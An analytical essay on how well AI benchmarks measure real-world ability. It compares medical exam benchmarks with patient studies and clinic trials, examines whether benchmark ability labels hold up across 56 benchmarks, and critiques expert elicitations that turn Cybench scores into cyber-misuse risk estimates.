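Medical researchers have asked experts to read models' work, watched members of the public ask chatbots for advice, and followed patients after AI-assisted clinic visits. We can therefore compare physicians' judgments of benchmarks with more direct measurements.

### Exam questions written for people

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, takes its multiple-choice questions from the US licensing exam, which physicians wrote to test future doctors. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the right drug. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *MedHELM* that language models answer about 99% of MedQA questions correctly.

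Decades of research support using the exam to assess people, including studies of how scores relate to doctors' later careers. But that relationship depends on who takes the exam. Every candidate has spent years in medical school, can hold a conversation, and can notice that someone is in pain. Examiners don't need to test for these things, and among such candidates, knowledge accounts for much of the difference between good and bad ones. A language model can have the knowledge without the rest, so the same score supports a weaker conclusion about a model.

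An exam question also supplies the relevant facts, which somebody in a clinic has to find first. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that working out which details to give a chatbot takes experience.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers should test benchmarks against clinical data instead of assuming that exams work for models as they do for people. They tried this on MedQA with records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, they found ten notes in which a physician's plan named the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer, then tested whether seven models could reach the same decision. Three of the seven show the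 range of results:

| Model | MedQA questions right | Hospital cases right | Cases right when the matching question was right | Cases right when the matching question was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

The last column follows from the other three because every question has ten cases, but it is not in the paper. For GPT-4, the value is (0.28 - 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.29, or 0.26.

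Alaa and colleagues compare the fourth column with the third, see little difference, and conclude that a right answer on the exam does not strongly predict a right decision in the hospital. This comparison somewhat understates how well MedQA predicts those decisions, because the third column includes the cases in the fourth. Comparing the last two columns shows that a right answer predicted a right decision well for PMY MedLlama but hardly at all for GPT-4.

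The evidence against using MedQA to choose between models is stronger. Across the seven models, the correlation between exam scores and accuracy on hospital cases is about -0.06. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, but excluding it raises the correlation to only 0.18. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and matching by diagnosis is crude because two patients with the same disease can differ greatly.

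Alaa and colleagues also used software to compare the content of the questions and the notes. The notes contained far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision, and MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis relative to treatment. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data has to leave the hospital.

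### MedHELM's list of medical tasks

Bedi and colleagues began with the tasks that make up medical work, as a job analysis does. They took 98 tasks from a published review and, with one clinician's help, arranged them in 21 groups under five headings, such as clinical decision support and administration. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties spent about half an hour on a survey. They sorted the groups under the headings and matched the researchers' arrangement 96.7% of the time. They also rated the list's coverage of routine medical work 4.21 out of 5 on average and made 107 comments.

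The 96.7% shows that the headings are clear, but clinicians could sort an incomplete list just as well. The comments were probably more useful. After reading them, the researchers expanded the list by nearly a quarter, to 121 tasks in 22 groups. The rating of 4.21 gave little reason to expect such a large increase.

The researchers then matched existing benchmarks to the groups and built new benchmarks to fill gaps. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), describes its 37 benchmarks as covering every group, but 15 of the 22 groups have only one benchmark each. The clinicians' survey was about the list of tasks, not about whether each benchmark measures the tasks it represents.

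That matters most for patient communication, where models got their highest scores (0.76 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1). In MedDialog, one of the benchmarks for messaging between patients and doctors, the model summarises a conversation that has already taken place. A model could do this perfectly without being able to get any information from a patient itself.

Three language models grade the written answers. To check them, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. On a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.43 among the clinicians and 0.47 between the AI graders and the clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the AI graders can substitute for clinicians. But the uncertainty range for the 0.47 is wide, from 0.10 to 0.69, and matching the clinicians' agreement is a low standard because they agreed only moderately with each other.

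### HealthBench's criteria for a good answer

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies to 5,000 health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a collection of medical benchmarks, explains that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations the physicians had listed. The physicians filtered these for realism, then wrote criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply tells the user to seek emergency care. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets.

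OpenAI said that HealthBench scores should reflect real-world impact, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Ethan Goh and Nigam Shah, two Stanford experts with medical training, called the benchmark a step in the right direction. OpenAI also reported that its April 2025 models outscored physicians who wrote their own replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

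Physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of the cases analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The analysis covered 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians, usually two for each combination of reply and criterion. The physicians judged criteria met 77% of the time, and two people giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

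Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. They disagreed most about whether a reply had sought missing context (30%), then about emergency referrals (25.8%). Both are essential when a worried person with no medical training asks for advice.

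Bedi and colleagues object that HealthBench tests only a single reply, so the model cannot ask a question and use the answer, and that its criteria reward long, cautious replies. A physician may tick off 20 correct points in a reply that a patient would find hard to use. The score does not depend on what the patient understands or does next.

### A randomised study of the public

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes an uplift study that measured this. The study's lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmark articles. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and a panel of doctors decided in advance what a person in each should do. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R) or, in the control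 group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants then said what the condition might be and where to seek help.

Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the study reports that the control group was better at identifying conditions than the people with chatbots, and chose the right next step about as often.

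Accuracy can fall by 60 percentage points even when people using a chatbot succeed at each step more often than they fail. Suppose a user has to describe the symptoms well enough and then recognise the right answer in the reply. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, users of a model that is right in 94.9% of cases will be right in only 34% (0.949 × 0.6 × 0.6).

The researchers studied about 30 conversations closely and found problems with both the users' messages and the model's replies. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from what users typed. One user reported severe stomach pains but left out where the pain was and how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones. The model suggested indigestion. In other conversations, the model named the right condition among several, but the user did not pick it out.

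The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model advised going to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without people did not predict this. The models did well on exam questions, and they did better with simulated patients, played by a second language model, than with real users. One reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026), is that real people often left out relevant information, unlike the simulated patients.

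The models were also weak at choosing the next step, which they got right only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario. Danielle Bitterman, a physician at Mass General Brigham who studies how patients use AI, thinks models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and much less from the kind of decision doctors learn to make through experience.

Goh objects that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Someone with real stomach pain doesn't have to remember from a written scenario where it hurts. OpenAI replied that it has retired the model in the study and that current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions could fix part of the problem, but the figure describes the models' behaviour rather than users' decisions. The GP in Business Standard says studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

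*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises favourable evidence from Cotte and colleagues, who studied how patients' plans and actual care changed after they used an AI tool for assessing symptoms. Patients became less uncertain and sought more appropriate care. A tool designed to assess symptoms may get better information from people than a general chatbot that relies on them to describe the problem.

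### Trials in clinics

Health workers are probably less likely to describe symptoms poorly. The largest trials tested an AI system that gives clinicians a second opinion in primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Penda had reviewed 100 outputs of an early version and found many helpful and none harmful. But OpenAI, which worked with Penda on a later version, acknowledges that the early version had only limited results.

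The later version, which checks the clinician's notes automatically, did better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians who reviewed records found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment when clinicians had the tool. A randomised trial followed in 16 of the clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that experts again preferred the records of AI-assisted visits. The odds that experts found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high for these visits as for visits without AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

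However, patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. A panel judged 92% of 1,000 of the tool's serious warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them.

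*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that better records meant better care that the trial was too small to detect. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient independently and, in 491 of the visits, compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians judged a sample of the plans from the written notes alone.

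The academic physicians preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The effect on laboratory testing was mixed. The model led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. Testing did not detect significantly more disease.

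Someone who reads only the notes can tell whether a plan fits the notes, but not whether the health worker missed a symptom. The model had the same limitation. Its feedback improved when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but it still closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Health workers were also little better than chance at choosing which of the model's recommendations to follow.

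In a study at a Boston clinic, the AI system collected the information itself, interviewing 98 patients up to five days before their appointments while physicians watched. In more than half of cases, its suggested diagnoses included the one later confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. It shows that patients can safely complete an AI interview under supervision, but not that the interviews improve their care.

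### What physicians could have foreseen

Medical schools have long taught the Calgary–Cambridge model of a consultation, in which the doctor builds rapport, gathers information, learns what worries the patient, explains the findings and agrees on a plan. MedQA's exam questions require none of these steps. A panel could have seen, just by comparing the questions with this list, that a high score would not show that a model can advise the public.

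In April 2025, ten months before the Oxford study appeared in *Nature Medicine*, Shah told Stanford Medicine (2025) that exam accuracy "doesn't tell us anything about what matters". That overstates the case, since a model that failed the exam would probably give worse advice, but Shah was right that passing it proves little. Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, had also suspected that tidy exam questions were a poor guide to how well chatbots work for real patients.

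None of them predicted how large the gap would be. A physician who noticed that MedQA doesn't test talking to patients could reasonably have expected users to identify the condition 80% of the time, or 40%. The physician could not have determined from the questions which figure was more likely, or whether a chatbot would help more than a search engine.

Knowing what the exam left out was also not enough to produce a better test. Alaa and colleagues describe a benchmark that has models interview simulated patients, because exam questions do not test history-taking. It tests whether a model asks good questions, but simulated patients may not make the mistakes real patients make, such as forgetting to mention a symptom or overlooking the right answer in a long reply. A list of a doctor's tasks would not include these mistakes, because patients make them. Experts would also have needed to list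 what the patient has to do, and GPs would have been good people to ask because they hear vague and incomplete accounts every day.

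## Fifty-six benchmarks: checking ability labels against model scores

Most benchmarks have no trials like the medical ones to compare them with. People still label them as tests of abilities such as reasoning or knowledge, based on what the questions seem to require. Researchers can partly check these labels by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models.

### What a correct label predicts

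The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out this check in 1959. Agreement between tests of the same ability is convergent evidence, and weaker agreement between tests of different abilities is discriminant evidence. In their framework, researchers also measure each ability by several methods, since two tests may agree only because they share a format.

Suppose a researcher gives many models four tests: a multiple-choice test of reasoning, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a written-answer version of each. The table shows three invented outcomes. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models identically, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and -1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

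| Pair of tests | Labels hold up | Format dominates | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different formats | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Different abilities, same format | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Different abilities and formats | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last column shows excellent convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence. A developer who knew only that a new reasoning test correlates at 0.8 with an old one could not tell whether the first or last column was correct.

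### Who assigned the labels

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They copied a short phrase describing what each benchmark measures from that benchmark's paper. If HELM, an earlier large comparison of models, had already categorized a benchmark, they used that category. Otherwise they grouped similar phrases themselves. This produced four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels, such as bias and refusal.

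The labels therefore mostly reflect how developers describe their benchmarks, which is weaker evidence than the judgment of subject-matter experts who have studied the items. Some groups are also very broad. "Reasoning" includes school mathematics, law school admission questions and deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. "Unsafe behavior" includes both WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, and a test of whether models flatter users.

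The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones, and another four on which scores depended on following an answer format. The instructions for bAbI, one of the second group, were to answer in one word, but 52 of its 1,000 items needed two words, and 47 of the models scored zero on those items.

### Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models alike

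Among the remaining capability benchmarks, pairs with the same label agreed fairly well on how models ranked, but no better than pairs with different labels. Without summarization, the average difference in agreement between the two kinds of pair was 0.00, as in the last column of the invented table.

In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues took each pair of benchmarks and predicted whether a model would answer individual items correctly, first from one ability estimate covering both benchmarks and then from a separate estimate for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Separate estimates raised the AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks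 differ from each other at least as much as they differ from knowledge benchmarks.

The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks with the same label. For bias, refusal and safety detection, many correlations were near or below zero. The researchers don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate, like the five signs of health added up in a newborn's Apgar score. Two benchmarks can also define bias differently, each for good reasons.

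The results for refusal and over-refusal seemed to support the method. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Model rankings on the two kinds of benchmark correlated at -0.42, which the researchers take as a sign that the two concepts are distinct. The correlation could equally mean that both kinds measure a single trait, readiness to refuse, which one rewards and the other penalizes.

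### Could the labels still be right?

Large, recent models tend to be better at nearly everything, which can make scores on very different tests rise together. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but that doesn't make height a measure of vocabulary. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they probably differed greatly in general ability.

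Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variation in every score, a specific ability such as reasoning for 10%, and chance for the rest. Two reasoning tests would then correlate at 0.9, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test at 0.8. Even though the labels would be correct, the difference would be hard to see in any one pair of tests, because with 53 models a true correlation of 0.8 can easily be measured as anything from 0.68 to 0.88.

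But averaging over many pairs should have revealed some of that difference, and Desai and colleagues found none, even when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. If the labels are right, specific abilities must add very little to the differences between these models, or the benchmarks must measure them poorly. The researchers acknowledge that general ability is a problem and suggest subtracting it from the scores before comparing them. Without that step, the result weakens the case for the labels but doesn't refute them. Either way, someone who already has a model's knowledge scores learns little more from its reasoning scores.

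### When format matters more than the label

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. Desai and colleagues found that the gender and race scores from one benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group from different benchmarks, by an average of 0.72. The correlation ought to be stronger between scores for the same group. Since no correlation can be higher than 1, those same-group correlations must have averaged 0.28 or less. A developer's choice of benchmark could therefore change which model looks least biased.

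The researchers also compared how well a shared format and a shared label predicted agreement among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They distinguished multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a key, and free answers that an AI judge grades. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When they grouped formats only by whether an AI judge graded the answers, sharing a label no longer predicted agreement.

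This second finding is weaker than it looks. In that comparison, AI judges graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and no other benchmarks, so much of the apparent effect of format could be the difference between refusing requests and solving problems. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, did rank models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but it is only one case.

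The most useful result may be about BBQ, a bias benchmark. The correlation between model rankings by BBQ accuracy and rankings on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation with other bias benchmarks. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

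A panel asked whether this item is relevant to bias would probably say yes, since it involves a stereotype. The researchers looked again because of the correlations, and reading the item suggested an explanation they could not have found from the correlations alone.

### Finding the items behind a label

Correlations between existing benchmarks cannot show that they all leave something out. *BenchBrowser*, by Harshita Diddee and colleagues, describes a search tool for finding such gaps. A user types in an intended use, such as "writing a function in the Go programming language". A language model writes three sample questions for that use in various formats, and the tool finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. A language model then removes obviously irrelevant items. A search takes about five seconds, and the user can read the remaining items to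 see what is missing.

To test the tool, ten practitioners in language processing judged the top 20 items for each of 71 uses, with three people per item. A relevant item counted as 1, a partly relevant one as 0.5 and an irrelevant one as 0. The average was 0.70 for new uses that practitioners had proposed and 0.96 for common topics such as law, but Diddee and colleagues had picked those topics because an AI judge already rated the tool highest on them. The practitioners often disagreed (kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.29), though mostly over whether an item was fully or partly relevant.

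The programming example shows how uneven coverage can be. When the request was for a function in Python, 87% of the retrieved items were relevant, compared with only 10% for Go. A high score for "programming" could therefore come largely from Python items. An AI judge rated the items' relevance, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The tool also relies on somebody thinking to ask about Go, and an expert's list of the parts of a capability would help with that.

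Diddee and colleagues then checked whether relevant items ranked eight models in the same order as a dedicated benchmark did. The models that scored best on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge ranked almost last on items retrieved from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. One of these texts explains how to learn about ancient Hinduism. But practitioners had rated the retrieved items at least partly relevant on average.

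### From yes-or-no labels to levels of demand

Experts can also label benchmarks by the mental abilities they require. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), AI researchers marked which of 14 abilities, such as planning or navigation, were absolutely necessary to solve each of 328 benchmarks. A panel of six, including specialists in psychology and economics, did the same for tasks at work, so that the project could estimate which occupations AI research might affect.

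The panel worked in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and counted an ability if at least two members chose it. All six members thought that negotiating requires communication and two thought it requires quantitative and logical reasoning, but the final table gives both abilities a 1. These yes-or-no labels don't show how much of each ability a task needs or how much the experts agreed.

Tolan and colleagues treated two abilities as distinct if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Reasoning and knowledge meet that standard even if they improve together in every model built so far. The researchers used their labels to count research activity, so they did not need to check whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly.

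Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, but rated single items instead of whole benchmarks. They used 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or above. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using written criteria and examples for each level. Five people also rated a sample of the items and settled their differences. Their agreed ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

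One scale measures the amount of work in an item. If a model gets each of ten easy sums right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, though the arithmetic is no harder. Without this scale, a long item could be mistaken for one that requires more ability.

The ratings offer one explanation for what Desai and colleagues found. A civil service exam that its developers present as a test of logical reasoning also depends considerably on several other abilities. If "reasoning" items need a lot of knowledge, models will rank similarly on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks even if the abilities are distinct. Zhou and colleagues found that the two abilities varied separately in the 15 models they tested. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that work through problems step by step gained in reasoning even when they were small. Labels for whole benchmarks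 may be too coarse to show this difference.

A stricter test of the ratings is whether they can predict which items a model will get right. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor to do this from the items' ratings. The predictors' average AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks absent from their training, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but much worse on new benchmarks. Using only a model's average score gives an AUC of 0.5, because it assigns every item the same chance of success.

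These are good results for ratings based on reading the items, but they don't confirm every scale, because six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set. Hard items tend to score high on many scales at once, so some of the predictive power probably comes from general difficulty, much as general ability may explain the correlations between benchmarks. The results also don't show that the predictor can forecast whether a model can help a patient or a novice in a laboratory, since it was forecasting success on other benchmark items.

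In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extended the method towards real work by asking 410 employees how important various abilities are in their jobs. They argue that experts can say what their own work demands much more reliably than they can judge an unfamiliar AI system, and that those demands change more slowly than models do. This seems right, and is a reason to ask a bench scientist what a task requires before asking whether a model could do it.

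Having one language model rate the items that test others may be circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies criteria that people wrote. This partly answers the worry, but a rater that has memorised an item might still underestimate how demanding it is. The employees' answers show which abilities matter most in a job but not what level of each is enough, so Prunty and colleagues recommend using the results to choose what to try out at work, and then trying it.

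## Cybench: experts turn solved tasks into probabilities of harm

Knowing which abilities a benchmark requires is not enough to tell how much harm to expect from a model that scores well on it. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asked security experts to estimate that harm. It started from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams get past some form of protection to find hidden text. Each puzzle is listed with the fastest human team's time, which ranges from a few minutes to about a day. Models that can't solve the quicker puzzles rarely solve the slower ones, so the hardest puzzle a model can solve roughly indicates its skill.

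### One step of an imagined attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a criminal group attacking a large company. They expressed the expected damage per year as the product of six factors: the number of such groups, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability of success at each of three steps, and the damage from a successful attack.

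Their pilot study covered only one of these parts, the probability that the group makes and deploys malware (harmful software) once it has completed the previous step. Professional forecasters in another study had put this at 25% for a group without a language model, and the experts received that figure as a baseline. For each of five puzzles, they then estimated the probability of success if the group had a model and that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. They had to assume that the group could use the model freely, so their estimates don't account for safeguards.

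The answer matters mostly as a ratio to the baseline. If the probability rises from 25% to 50% and nothing else changes, the expected damage doubles.

### Two hours, five puzzles

The pilot used structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting estimates from experts. The experts met online for two hours in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Each puzzle got 15 minutes:

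1. For seven and a half minutes, the experts read a description of the puzzle and wrote down a private estimate, with a short reason.
2. For five minutes, they looked at the estimates of others in their group and discussed them with a moderator.
3. In the last two and a half minutes, they revised their estimates.

The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody had to agree. The researchers averaged the final answers.

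They had invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, two of those could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people's answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. These are the final estimates of the five experts whose answers the paper gives for all five puzzles:

| Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Average |
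|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as 30% to 35% for the models of early 2025 and 40% to 65% for a model that solves all of Cybench. The experts seem to have considered the puzzles themselves as well as the solve times. The third puzzle took the fastest team almost three times as long as the second, but the average estimate hardly changed, because some experts thought the third was more tedious than difficult.

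### A disagreement about validity

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the harder puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real operations involve many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Both groups had the same information about the same imaginary model, but they disagreed about the conceptual validity of Cybench, meaning how much its puzzles reveal about criminals' work.

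Averaging the experts' answers hides the split between the two groups. For the hardest puzzle, the average is 58%, but nobody gave an answer between 38% and 70%. The average also depends on how many experts happened to be left in each group. With two from Group A and three from Group B, it would have been about 51%. If everything else stays the same, Group B's answer implies about 1.5 times the baseline damage, and Group A's implies almost three times.

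The stated range of 40% to 65% is narrower than the spread of the experts' answers, which ran from 38% to 75%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for five answers would run from about 35% to 81%. Even that is too narrow if members of a group share errors, which is likely because they discussed each puzzle before giving their final answers. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network.

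### What the pilot's numbers can bear

Participants had only seven and a half minutes to understand a puzzle that took the fastest team five and a half hours. One expert called the fourth puzzle very impressive but admitted not understanding every stage of it. Participants also asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. Murray and colleagues noticed that participants were answering with different assumptions.

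The 25% baseline that experts were given may have anchored their answers, so that they adjusted it slightly upwards instead of working out their own figure. All of the final answers for the easiest puzzle were between 25.5% and 30%. Such small increases may still be reasonable, because the baseline also indicates how skilled the criminals are. One expert reasoned that a group with a 25% chance of success probably already has the skills that the easiest puzzle tests. The researchers could have measured the anchoring by giving some experts a baseline of 10% and others 40%, then comparing how much each group's estimates rose. The order of the puzzles is another problem, since some experts said they felt an urge to raise their estimate each time.

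The researchers acknowledge the small sample, the short time and the upward pull. They note that such studies often have few participants because leading experts are hard to recruit, and they suggest treating Group B's estimates as the least help to expect. That seems too generous, because five people can't establish a minimum, even if they were more cautious than Group A, and both groups started from the same 25%.

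The study's best defence is that it identified where the experts disagree. It suggests that the largest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world, and that building more puzzles of this kind won't help. It recommends uplift studies and research into why experts disagree about a test's validity. I think the pilot also supports, fairly well, the modest conclusion that a model able to solve the hardest puzzle would make the criminals more likely to succeed. All five experts thought so, but the pilot doesn't show whether the increase would be 13 percentage points or 50.

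### The follow-up and its simulated experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It added a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, and replaced the single workshop with two rounds of estimates that experts made in their own time, with an online discussion in between.

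For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers asked each expert to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. Each of the 50 estimates included a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

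Both the humans and the model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Two shortfalls of 70% leave 9% of the original product (0.3 × 0.3), which helps explain why the two sets of estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

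The close agreement on probabilities is less impressive because the humans and the model saw the same baselines. Suppose the baseline is 50%, the humans estimate 60% and the model estimates 57%. The model's probability is only 5% lower than the humans', but its estimate of what AI adds is 30% lower, at 7 percentage points instead of 10.

The model also made some odd errors. It sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that such a system could solve all the easier ones too. In two scenarios, its estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected damage. One reason it gave was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The expected damage also fell because the baselines had long upper tails, which raise an average, and the model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Humans made errors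 too. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated both SaferAI studies with panels of language models. How closely a model agrees with experts depends on which model and which experts are compared. On the pilot's questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Group A by 12.8 points, and its estimates were mostly higher. In SaferAI's earlier experiments, the simulated experts had resembled the more conservative humans.

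Five personas also provide much less independent judgment than five experts would. In the ransomware scenario, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points, but by only 0.5 after exchanging views. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the method is also circular, because the estimates of danger come from the same kind of system whose danger is in question.

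Language models may be more useful for finding bad questions. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their panels of simulated experts gave strangely low figures for ransom payments. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was only about the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Testing questions on models first costs little, and it might have prevented some of the confusion that caused the pilot to lose two of its seven experts.

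### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI gave every expert equal weight. In the follow-up, Murray and colleagues checked whether people whose estimates were far from the group average also reported more uncertainty. Some did, but others hardly did. This check can't identify who is accurate because, as they note, the whole group could be wrong.

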